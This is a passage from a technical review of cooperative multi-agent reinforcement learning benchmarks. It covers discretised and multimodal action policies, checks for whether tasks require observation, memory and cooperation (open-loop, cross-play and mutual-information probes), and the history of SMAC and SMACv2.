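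The standard version of FACMAC, whose mixing function rises with each agent's value, beat MADDPG on a predator-prey game and on the Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks in the paper. The centralised gradient made no difference on a simulated swimmer divided between 2 agents, but helped considerably with 10 agents and a factored critic. COMIX, a baseline that keeps QMIX's factored values, did about as well as FACMAC. Each COMIX agent searches for its highest-value action by drawing 64 random actions, fitting a Gaussian to the best 6 and drawing again. Factoring the value therefore seems to have mattered more in these tasks than how the agents found their actions. In a variant of the predator-prey game where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do, standard FACMAC and MADDPG learned nothing useful, but FACMAC with an unrestricted mixing function learned to capture the prey.

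### Discretisation

The remaining option is to replace the continuous torques with a list of discrete choices. If a robot arm has seven joints and each can push fully one way, push fully the other way or do nothing, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Two arms have $3^{14} = 4{,}782{,}969$. Giving each joint its own three outputs reduces this to 42 outputs for two arms.

| | One arm | Two arms |
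| --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination, 3 values per joint | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| Each joint separately, 3 values | 21 | 42 |
| Every combination, 9 values per joint | about 4.8 million | about 23 trillion |
| Each joint separately, 9 values | 63 | 126 |

Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, made this work by treating the joints of a single robot as a cooperative team. Their method, DecQN, averages one value per joint,

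$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} Q_j(s, a_j),$$

so the best joint action is simply each joint's best action. With two or three values per joint, DecQN performed competitively with leading actor-critic methods on tasks with up to 38 action dimensions.

Discretisation makes actions less precise. With $K$ evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are $2/(K-1)$ apart, which is 1 for three values and 0.067 for 31. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) used 31 values per joint to run methods like QMIX on Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

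The other drawback is that a sum of separate values cannot express "push left only if the other joint pushes left". In a game that rewards two players for choosing matching extremes and penalises opposite ones, DecQN did not reliably find a good pair when the game lasted one step and the penalty was high. It solved a version where the actions accelerated a point mass over 1,000 steps. Both players could observe the velocity, so each could choose the action that fitted the current direction of motion.

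### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each chooses a sideways position, where +1 is a metre north of the centre line and −1 is a metre south. They pass safely if their positions differ by at least a metre. The team learns from recorded examples that contain two safe joint actions, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), equally often.

A Gaussian fitted to either robot's positions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the robots execute the mean, both stay in the middle and collide. If they sample, the gap between them is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and it exceeds a metre 48% of the time.

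A policy with two peaks, one at +1 and one at −1, matches each robot's recorded behaviour exactly. But if the robots choose independently, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so they pick the same side half the time. In the recorded joint policy, the robots always pick opposite sides, with probability 1/2 for each of the two arrangements, and no product of separate policies can reproduce this.

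| Policy | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian for each robot, mean action | 0% |
| Gaussian for each robot, sampled | 48% |
| Two peaks for each robot, chosen independently | 50% |
| Joint policy with two peaks | 100% |
| Fixed rule: robot 1 north, robot 2 south | 100% |

The fixed rule needs only one peak in each robot's action distribution, and the robots can often learn it by trial and error. If robot 1 happens to go north slightly more often, robot 2 does better by going south, and the difference grows. Averaging is therefore a danger mainly when agents learn from mixed recordings, or when two robots share a network and receive identical observations. Measuring sideways movement relative to each robot's own body can also remove the problem, because "keep right" then sends two oncoming robots to opposite sides.

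Online learning can still get stuck. In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) built a task with good actions near −0.5 and +0.5 and a penalty for moving away from 0. Actions near −0.5 also have at most a 0.5% chance of reaching a very valuable state. A Gaussian policy that started at 0 kept shrinking around 0, while an unrestricted policy grew a peak on each side and found the valuable state. Under the assumptions of the paper's theorem, a single Gaussian agent reaches that state with probability at most 0.45. When all $n$ agents must succeed, the bound is $0.45^n$, or about 4% for four agents. The reward was designed to produce this failure, so the bound is little evidence of how common it is.

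### What policies with several peaks add

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and uses a network to remove the noise step by step until an action remains. A flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field. Both can turn a single noise distribution into separate clusters of actions, such as one at each side of the corridor.

In *Diffusing to Coordinate*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a diffusion policy and trained the team online. On ten tasks, including several from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, their method, OMAD, needed 2.5 to 5 times fewer steps than the strongest competitors. On a four-legged robot split between two agents, OMAD had visited 68% of a grid of states after 250,000 steps, compared with 55% for HASAC, which uses Gaussian policies. These gains probably don't come from the diffusion policies alone, because OMAD also has a critic that predicts the whole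 distribution of returns. Two other diffusion methods, adapted from single-agent work, learned more slowly than OMAD or ended with lower scores.

OMAD's agents still draw their actions independently, so in the corridor they could find both solutions and then collide half the time until training settled on one. In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) instead trained one flow policy on the whole team's recorded actions. Since robots must act separately, their method, MAC-Flow, then trains a fast policy for each agent to copy its part of the joint action and raise the team's estimated value. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo datasets, MAC-Flow averaged a return of 2,749, compared with 2,430 for a diffusion method. On SMAC, it chose actions about 14.5 times faster than diffusion methods.

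However, splitting the policy loses some of the coordination. In a small task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, Lee and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much one agent's action reveals about another's. It was strong in the joint policy early in training but stayed below about 0.1 in the separate policies. In the corridor, copying alone cannot preserve the link between the robots' choices, so the value term has to push the robots towards one convention.

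A single robot can have the same difficulty. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by imitation with 512 values per action coordinate. A policy that chose every coordinate independently in one pass succeeded on 27.1% of attempts in the RoboCasa kitchen simulator. Refining the choices over several passes, so that each could depend on the others, raised success to 53.9%, compared with 52.7% for a continuous flow policy. Sharpening the one-pass predictions towards what the observation implied raised success to 49.2%. The one-pass policy failed mainly because it chose incompatible values for different coordinates, and limited precision mattered much less.

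Robots that keep reacting to one another may be able to coordinate with simpler action distributions at each step. In an example from *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), a policy with one Gaussian per step produced routes on both sides of an obstacle, because small early differences grew as the agent moved. In the corridor, a robot that sees its partner drift north can go south. Coordination is hardest when agents make a single simultaneous choice, so a benchmark that gives them time and a clear view of each other is an easier test.

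The advantage of having several options grows with the number of robots. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) placed two to eight agents on a circle and sent each to the opposite point. A planner that considered one option per agent found far fewer collision-free paths as the number of agents grew. A planner that considered two options per agent and coordinated which ones they chose kept a high success rate up to five agents.

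### When full on or full off is enough

A task can allow any torque even if only the largest ones earn reward. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the Gaussian policy in four learning algorithms with one that samples either the minimum or maximum action in each dimension. These policies generally did as well as the originals on standard single-agent tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The Gaussian policies also often learned to choose extreme actions.

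Optimal control theory explains why. Suppose the action $a$, between −1 and 1, affects the robot's motion linearly, as a torque does. Let $q$ be the benefit to future reward of pushing slightly harder in the positive direction. The best action at that instant depends on what the reward charges for effort:

| Cost of effort | Quantity to maximise | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $qa$ | −1 or +1, whichever matches the sign of $q$ |
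| Proportional to size | $qa - \lvert a \rvert$ | 0 if $\lvert q \rvert < 1$, otherwise −1 or +1 |
| Proportional to the square | $qa - a^2$ | $q/2$, limited to between −1 and 1 |

The theory assumes continuous time and leaves the action undetermined in borderline cases such as $q = 0$. Even so, it suggests that a benchmark which rewards speed and ignores effort will often favour on-off control. On a pole-balancing task that penalised effort, the on-off policy could swing the pole up and hold it, but it kept being penalised for using large forces where tiny ones would do.

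Later work found much the same with slightly finer grids. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) cut each action dimension of 20 continuous tasks into seven values, and PPO scored about as well as it had with continuous actions. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) started with coarse actions and added finer ones during training, to combine easy exploration with smoother control. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026), an on-off policy scored highest of all methods on two walking and running tasks, with 967 and 738 points.

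### The check

The test for a new benchmark follows directly: train a coarse discretised baseline and see whether its score drops. Every coarse action is also available to the continuous policy, so the best possible coarse return $J_K^*$, with $K$ values per joint, cannot exceed the best continuous return $J^*$. A trained policy falls short of its best possible return by some learning error, $e_K$ or $e$. The measured drop is then

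$$\underbrace{(J^* - J_K^*)}_{\text{value of fine control}} + \underbrace{(e_K - e)}_{\text{difference in learning}}.$$

Only the first term concerns the task. If the coarse policy matches the continuous one, the benchmark gives no evidence that current methods benefit from fine control, even if its action space is continuous. If the coarse policy scores lower, it may just be a poor baseline. Nooranbakht and colleagues ran DecQN with its published settings, without tuning, and it scored 9 on a reaching task where another discretised method scored 953. Using that run as the check would have led to the wrong conclusion that the task needs fine control.

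A sound check keeps the learning algorithm fixed and changes only the actor's output, for example from a Gaussian to a choice among three values for each joint, then repeats the run with 9 and 31 values. If the score recovers as the grid gets finer, precision probably matters. If it stays low even at 31, the problem is probably the discretised learner. Imitation is a second test that mostly removes exploration from the comparison. Seyde and colleagues trained on-off policies to copy Gaussian ones in 2021, and the copies did well on every task tested except a humanoid.

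The learning term can also hide a need for fine control, particularly when rewards are sparse. Extreme actions carry an agent further from its starting point, so coarse policies often explore better. In the same 2021 experiments, some tasks combined sparse rewards with a penalty on effort. The Gaussian policies learned to save effort and earned no reward, while the on-off policies solved the tasks. A policy that chooses from a list of values can also give high probability to two separate actions, so it may beat a Gaussian policy in a corridor for reasons unrelated to precision. For a long task with delayed rewards, the check should therefore include a version with dense rewards, where exploration matters less.

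Control frequency and the effort penalty can both distort the result. A heavy robot that alternates between full force and no force at 100 Hz moves almost as if it applied half force, so on-off control looks better at high frequencies. The check should therefore run at the benchmark's own frequency. The effort penalty lowers the return of an on-off policy even when it completes the task. Reporting deliveries separately from return shows whether the coarse team failed to carry the box or only wasted energy.

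A designer can make a task require fine control. Suppose the shared load slips if the robots press with less than 20 newtons and breaks above 30, while each arm can press with 100. Full force breaks the load and no force drops it, so a three-valued policy can succeed only if it switches fast enough for the arms to smooth the pulses into a force between 20 and 30 newtons.

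## How to check that a task requires cooperation and memory

A team can get a high return on a task that doesn't require teamwork, memory or even observations. Removing one of these, retraining from scratch and comparing the returns shows whether the task needs it. If the return doesn't drop, the task didn't need what was removed. The checks below start with those that take the least compute, and a task that fails an early check may not be worth testing further.

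### Without observations

An open-loop policy receives only the time step and perhaps the agent's identity, while a blind policy receives no input. *SMACv2* (2022) found that open-loop teams can still do well on many of the original StarCraft battles. This is because if every episode starts alike and the simulator responds predictably, one good sequence of actions solves every episode, and the policy only has to store it. Two robots could deliver a box the same way if it always stood in the same spot.

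A blind feed-forward policy is weaker than a blind recurrent one, since its input never changes and it must draw every action from one fixed distribution. The recurrent policy's input is also constant, but its memory changes at each step, so it can count steps and is in practice an open-loop policy. Papers that report a "blind" result should therefore name the type of network.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Prediction Game, which seems impossible to play blind. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' current actions. The shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent observes only the previous actions of its two neighbours. Recurrent IPPO agents with observations scored 9.97 on average over ten seeds, close to the best possible score. Blind agents scored 8.94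 with a recurrent network and 9.23 with a feed-forward one. A blind feed-forward agent has the same action distribution at every step, so the team must have settled on nearly constant behaviour that everyone could predict without observations.

The blind team has to train blind. Blanking out the observations of a finished policy will probably ruin its performance, but that only shows that this particular policy used them. With dense rewards, a blind team also collects some return for moving roughly the right way, as blind agents do on some MABrax locomotion tasks, so its raw return means little without a scale. A useful number is the fraction of the distance it covers between random behaviour and the full team:

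$$\frac{J_{\text{blind}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

A value near 1 means the task does not test memory or reacting to a partner. The usual fix is to randomise the starting positions so that no fixed sequence of actions works in every episode. A value near 0 shows that the agents need some observation, but this could be a robot's own joint angles. Retraining with only the observation entries that describe the partner hidden tests cooperation more directly.

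### Without memory

The second check compares a feed-forward policy with a recurrent one. In their 2026 audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues paired training runs that shared a seed, an environment and an algorithm, and computed the gap in mean evaluation return for each pair:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}).$$

They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and computes how often random signs would produce a sum at least that large. It doesn't assume that returns follow a bell curve, which suits reinforcement learning, where a few runs often collapse. With $n$ pairs the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^n$, so four pairs can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, while ten can reach about 0.001.

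Memory helped significantly in 16 of the 37 scenarios. Five of the other 21 come from the original Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the players see everything, so they don't need memory. It is less clear why memory didn't help significantly in the 11 layouts of Overcooked V2, which deliberately hides information from the players. Either the players can see what they need when they need it, or the recurrent learners failed to use what they remembered.

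The second explanation is plausible because recurrent networks are harder to train. A recurrent policy can always ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy can't be worse than the best feed-forward one. Yet on one of the original Overcooked layouts, the recurrent policies scored 220 points lower at the median, a gap that only the learning process can explain.

Testing a policy that sees the simulator's full state helps explain why a recurrent policy scores no higher than a feed-forward one. If the full-state policy also scores no higher than a feed-forward policy with ordinary observations, there is little useful hidden information to recover from memory. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that MAPPO with the full state did about as well on SMACv2 as policies with partial observations. If the full-state policy scores much higher and the recurrent one doesn't, the hidden information matters,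 and either the learner failed to extract it from the history or the history doesn't contain it.

### With one controller for the whole team

The third check compares the team with a single controller that receives every agent's observations and chooses the joint action. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this controller as an essential baseline and an upper bound on what separate agents can achieve, since it can do anything they can do and also pool their information. The difference between the two returns is how much the team loses by acting separately. If it is close to zero, the task may still be hard, but not because the agents have separate views or make separate choices. The comparison is easy to set up for Multi-Agent MuJoCo, because Peng and colleagues made those tasks by dividing up single-agent robots and keeping the original reward.

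The bound applies to the best possible policies, and a trained controller can fall below it. Cardei and colleagues tested one in the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), where agents divide up jobs scattered over a grid. With three agents and 12 jobs, the central controller, a DQN, got a return of 504, while separate agents trained with MAPPO got 513. Each agent had 15 actions, so the controller needed $15^3 = 3{,}375$ outputs. With five agents it would have needed 759,375, and they could not run it. This baseline takes much less compute with continuous actions, because a Gaussian policy for two seven-jointed arms outputs only 14 means and 14 standard deviations.

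Even if the gap is large, the task may not need two robots, since one may be able to move the box alone. To find out, a designer can freeze one robot, train the other, and compare its success rate and delivery time with the pair's.

### With a different partner

Two agents that trained together may depend on habits that only they share. Research on zero-shot coordination, the problem of cooperating with a partner one has never met, measures this by training the same algorithm several times and exchanging members between the resulting teams. For two-player teams $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

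$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\Big),$$

where $\pi_1^2$ is the second player of the first team. The self-play score is the return of a team with its own members, and the quantity of interest is average self-play minus average cross-play.

Suppose that half the training runs in the corridor from the previous section end with robot 1 passing to the north, and half with robot 1 passing to the south. Every team passes safely with its own members. When robots are swapped between teams, two with the same convention still pass, while two with opposite conventions always collide. Average cross-play is therefore 50%, and the gap between self-play and cross-play is 50 percentage points, although each pairing scores either 0% or 100%. Wolski and colleagues saw a similar clustering of cross-play scores in Yokai, a cooperative game, and concluded that the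 check needs enough seeds to catch every cluster.

They also took two precautions worth copying. First, they discarded the 11 of 22 implementations whose average self-play score fell below a threshold, because swaps between incompetent agents are uninformative. Second, they used each seed in only one pairing when estimating the error. Eight seeds give 28 possible pairs, but at most four can be formed without reusing a seed, and treating all 28 as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

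Different seeds of one program were an acceptable substitute for programs written by different people. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations. This result covers only one game and one coordination algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that partners from the same algorithm are still too similar, and pairs its agents with 40 others from four self-play methods.

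A large gap between agents' scores with their training partners and with separately trained partners shows that each agent's success depends on what its partner does, which is useful in a cooperative benchmark. The drawback is that agents can succeed through an arbitrary agreement. A small gap is ambiguous because the agents may respond well to any competent partner, or the partner may not matter. Pairing a trained agent with one that acts randomly distinguishes these cases. If the pair still scores well, the task doesn't need cooperation.

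In the Prediction Game, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones that cycle through the actions, repeating each for a few steps and starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Scores roughly halved, from 9.97 to 4.80 for the recurrent team and from 9.23 to 4.62 for the blind feed-forward team. The recurrent agents could see their neighbours' previous actions but did hardly better than the blind ones, so they had probably never learned to use what they saw.

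A repeat of the experiment included the scripted partners from the start of training. This time the recurrent agents learned to recognise the cycles, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. The same algorithm and networks could use observations and memory once the game rewarded their use. This is good evidence that task design can determine which abilities agents learn, although it comes from one small game and one algorithm. A load-carrying benchmark could similarly include some training episodes with a scripted partner that walks at an unpredictable pace.

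### Statistical probes

All four checks compare returns. The 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues adds measurements of how the trained agents choose their actions. These use mutual information again, now between histories and observations as well as actions. History-action relevance measures what an agent's history $H$ reveals about its action $A$ beyond what its current observation $O$ already reveals:

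$$\text{HAR} = I(H_t^i;\, A_t^i \mid O_t^i).$$

Dividing by the uncertainty about the action given the observation gives HAR, a number between 0 and 1. HAR is close to 1 when the box blocks a robot's view and the robot steps left or right depending on where it last saw its partner.

Private information flow applies the same idea across agents. It measures how much agent $i$'s history and observation help to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond $j$'s own history and observation. Action coupling is the information that two agents' simultaneous actions carry about each other once both current observations are known. Directed information captures influence over time:

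$$\text{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i;\, A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j),$$

where $\tau_{t-1}^i$ is everything agent $i$ saw and did up to step $t-1$. In one small task, a speaker that knows the goal sends signals to a listener that has to walk there. Normalised directed information exceeded 0.15 in this task, the highest of the three the audit examined closely.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are often positive even when the true value is zero. To correct for this, the audit shuffles each agent's actions within each episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks the link between its actions and what was happening at the time. A probe counts as positive only if its value on the real data exceeds its average on the shuffled data. For each scenario, the audit uses the highest value for any agent under any of four training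 set-ups (IPPO or MAPPO, recurrent or feed-forward), so a property counts as absent only if no agent shows it in any set-up.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
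| All suites | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The last row also includes StarCraft-style maps and MABrax. Only the Multi-Particle Environments, small tasks with moving points, meet every criterion in every scenario. HAR exceeded its shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in fewer than half of them. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track history that doesn't help them.

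That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because estimates of both HAR and private information flow can be positive when the true value is zero. A feed-forward policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true HAR is exactly zero. On one StarCraft-style map, however, the audit measured 0.07 for feed-forward IPPO and 0.05 for recurrent MAPPO. True private information flow is zero for every decentralised team, because each agent acts only on its own history. Once that history is known, information about a teammate can't improve the prediction of the agent's action. Positive measurements must come from the approximations, probably because agents see related things and the estimator can't fully subtract what an agent already knew. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation.

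The measurements still seem to detect real differences between tasks, since private information flow appeared in one of five layouts of the original Overcooked and in nine of eleven in the version that hides information. A stricter baseline for HAR would be its value for a feed-forward policy on the same task. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge the bias, which they expect to be worst with long histories or large action spaces. A long task with continuous actions has both, so the probes are least reliable on the benchmarks that readers of this report are likely to build.

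Two other limits apply even to a perfect estimator. The probes describe only the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and a stronger algorithm might solve the same task differently. A fixed convention can also hide coordination. If robot 1 always passes to the north and robot 2 always to the south, they never collide, but the coupling is zero because neither action is uncertain and so neither can carry information about the other.

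Statistical dependence between two agents' actions doesn't show that one influences the other. Suppose two robots walk in single file and slow down as each reaches a ramp. The first robot's slowing predicts the second's, so directed information may be positive even though the second robot reacts only to the ramp. A designer can check for influence with the save-and-replay method for measuring reward delay, by changing what the first robot does and observing whether the second responds. The audit includes a simpler intervention, adding noise to the observations in two tasks. As the probe predicted, returns fell further in the task where actions depended more on observations, but two tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

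### How the team earned its return

Process measures count events visible in a recording, so they need no estimator. When two agents in STAT choose the same job, the closer one keeps it and the other stands idle for a step. Cardei and colleagues count these conflicts and the idle agents, and also measure how widely the team spreads over the jobs and how many jobs it finishes per step.

Comparing every pair of methods on nine versions of the task gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the two methods' returns differed by at most 1%, but in 38 of those 121, one method left agents idle at least twice as often as the other. A clear example, from the largest version with five agents and 100 jobs, is the comparison between MAA2C, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, and IQL, which trains each agent separately by Q-learning.

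| | MAA2C | IQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | 6,090 | 6,106 |
| Conflicts per decision point | 0.016 | 0.101 |
| Agents left idle per decision point | 0.017 | 0.154 |
| Jobs finished per step | 0.198 | 0.203 |

IQL's agents got in each other's way about six times as often, but this did not hurt their performance. This is probably because a conflict delays one agent by one step, while finishing 100 jobs takes about 500 steps. Return is therefore a fair summary of performance in STAT, but a poor guide to how well the same policies would work in tasks where conflicts cause collisions.

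Process measures only make sense next to a count of completed work, because few conflicts can also mean that little is happening. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO blocked each other in 0.16% of attempted moves and made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while those trained with IPPO blocked each other in 2.3% of moves and made 2.7 deliveries.

A low return doesn't show whether agents failed to coordinate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) distinguishes coordination failures, which come from agents' incompatible choices, from failures caused by one agent's inability to act well alone. Its method looks for likely failures before running an episode. Agents that share a reward should estimate similar returns from the same starting state, so if one estimates 100 and another 20, that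 state is worth testing. In most of the paper's experiments, this found more low-return episodes than random testing did. The method needs a separate value estimate for each agent, so it doesn't work for MAPPO with a shared critic.

For the two robots carrying a box, the equivalent of a conflict is wasted force. They need to squeeze the box from both sides, but they waste force when they push in opposite directions along the route. The simulator can record how much force along the route cancels out, as well as the tilt of the box and the share of the weight on each arm. The averages should include only the steps in which both robots are holding the box, because otherwise a team that drops it immediately would appear to waste no force.

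## SMAC and SMACv2: short battles with discrete actions

Before 2019, researchers in cooperative MARL mostly tested their methods on small problems of their own, which made results hard to compare. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) introduced a common benchmark, SMAC, which soon became the field's default. Its tasks are short and its actions are discrete, so it can't test how well methods handle long horizons or continuous actions. Its history is still relevant because it is a well-documented case of a benchmark that stopped being useful for ranking methods and was partly fixed by a redesign, SMACv2.

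### One battle, step by step

SMAC uses only the fighting from the strategy game StarCraft II, without the economy or base-building. On the map 3s5z, for example, each side has three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. A separate agent controls each of the eight units on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side.

1. Each agent observes the units within 9 map units of its own: their distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one.
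2. Each agent picks one action from a list: move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a particular enemy. It can attack only enemies within 6 map units, so it has to move in before it can fire. Dead units have a single "do nothing" action. The list therefore has six entries plus one per enemy, which makes 14 on 3s5z and 70 on a map with 64 enemies.
3. The game advances by 8 frames and the team receives a shared reward.

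The default reward is the damage dealt, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the maximum return is about 20. Winning makes up a smaller share of the reward when the enemy army is larger. A Marine has 45 hit points, so on 3m (three Marines against three) the winning bonus is 200 of 365 possible points, or 55%. On 27m_vs_30m it is 200 of 1,850, or 11%. According to *JaxMARL* (2023), a random policy earns a scaled return of about 10 out of 20 on that map.

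Return is therefore a poor measure of success. Samvelyan and colleagues' main metric is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before the step limit. Running out of time counts as a defeat.

To win, agents usually have to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a dying one. On 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating from the Zealots while shooting at them. On corridor, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage to hold off 24 Zerglings.

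### How long a battle lasts

StarCraft II runs at 22.4 frames a second at its usual playing speed, so one SMAC step lasts about 0.36 seconds. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a documentation page, lists step limits for 23 maps, including these:

| Map | Team against enemy | Step limit | Game seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3m | 3 against 3 | 60 | 21 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 70 | 25 |
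| 2s3z | 5 against 5 | 120 | 43 |
| 3s5z | 8 against 8 | 150 | 54 |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 180 | 64 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 against 5 | 250 | 89 |
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 400 | 143 |

The median limit is 150 steps, and 17 of the 23 maps allow 180 or fewer. Battles end earlier if all units on one side die. The longest maps last longer in game time than the 30-second box carry, but they involve fewer decisions because each agent makes fewer than three per second.

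Reward delays are mostly short as well, since agents are rewarded for damage immediately. The main exception is 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps, which Samvelyan and colleagues describe as a delayed-reward problem. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but this makes few of its maps long-horizon tasks. The median delay would be at most 30 steps on 3m and 200 on corridor.

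### From a hard test to an easy one

Samvelyan and colleagues released SMAC with PyMARL, a code library that implements QMIX, VDN, COMA and two other methods. Their evaluation rules require using unmodified maps, running 32 test battles at regular intervals, and reporting the median of several training runs. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a single gaming graphics card. The maps looked hard. A simple script that sent the whole team after the nearest enemy won no battles on nine of the 14 maps, even though it ignored the limits on what each unit could see.

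In 2019, QMIX had the best overall results, with win rates of 97% on 3s5z, 70% on 5m_vs_6m, 3% on 6h_vs_8z and 1% on corridor. Two years later, Yu and colleagues' versions of IPPO and MAPPO won almost every battle on corridor, and about half of the suite was no longer useful for ranking the leading methods. Their training budget may explain part of the rise in win rates.

### Winning without looking

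Each SMAC map has the same units in the same places every time. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested how far a team could get by memorising a map. They trained open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX, whose agents received only their identity and the time step, and compared them with versions that also received the normal observations. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network still had the full state during training. The table groups 11 maps by result and includes QMIX's 2019 win rates with normal observations.

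| Result of the open-loop policies | Maps | QMIX win rates in 2019, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2s3z, 1c3s5z, 3s5z, bane_vs_bane | 99%, 97%, 97%, 85% |
| At least one method did well | MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m | 69%, 58%, 49% |
| Neither method learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | 70%, 3%, 2%, 1% |

Most of the maps that need no observations were already easy in 2019. Except for 5m_vs_6m, the maps where open-loop policies failed are ones that QMIX could barely win. An open-loop policy's failure to learn doesn't prove that a map needs observations, though. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing while open-loop QMIX did well.

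The open-loop policies also had some information about the battle, because they still received a list of legal actions at each step. An attack is legal only when its target is in range, so a policy that always prefers to attack enemy 3 reacts to the battle by firing only when enemy 3 comes close. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can ignore most of what they observe on many maps, but weaker evidence that a fixed sequence of actions would win.

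In a second test, Ellis and colleagues fitted a new network to predict a trained QMIX team's joint value with every feature of the state and observations hidden. Its error was only 5 to 10% of the average value for most of an episode. I find this less convincing than the win rates, because a team that wins in much the same way every time gets its rewards at predictable times, even if it has to react constantly to win.

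### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 keeps the game and the interface but makes three changes:

- **Random start positions.** In some battles, the team starts scattered on one side of the map, with the enemies in mirror-image positions. In others, it starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
- **Random unit types.** The environment draws each unit from three types, two with a probability of 45% and a special one with 10%. A team of five can therefore start in $3^5 = 243$ ways, before counting positions. The enemy gets the same units, plus a few extra on the harder maps.
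- **Real sight and attack ranges.** Each unit type has its own ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2, so agents can no longer treat a Stalker and a Zealot alike.

Ellis and colleagues trained several methods for 10 million steps on the new maps, with three seeds each. Teams won about as often as they lost against armies of equal size, and rarely won when outnumbered, particularly at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did best, while MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. The open-loop policy failed on every map, which was the aim of the redesign.

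Most of SMACv2's added difficulty comes from its randomness. On the five-unit maps, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles when start positions were fixed, as in SMAC. Using fewer unit types also made the maps much easier, but restoring SMAC's ranges made little difference. A feed-forward MAPPO policy did clearly worse than a recurrent one, though it still learned to play reasonably well.

Random starts don't force agents to rely on one another's information, so Ellis and colleagues added an optional version called the extended partial observability challenge. In its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, and the enemy stays invisible to teammates even at close range. This version also removes the list of legal actions, which would otherwise reveal hidden enemies. With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving some maps when every agent could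 see all enemies in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates under the recommended setting. The gap shows that the hidden information is valuable, but not how much of it a team could recover, since the agents have no message channel and can only signal through their behaviour.

### The 2026 probes on SMAX

Running StarCraft II is slow and takes a lot of memory, so *JaxMARL* includes SMAX, a simplified copy that runs on graphics processors. It has maps modelled on both SMAC and SMACv2, and it was SMAX that Tessera and colleagues used in their 2026 audit. These are the results that the earlier table left out, as the number of maps on which each property appeared:

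| | SMAC-style maps (9) | SMACv2-style maps (3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory raises returns | 9 | 3 |
| Private information flow | 6 | 2 |
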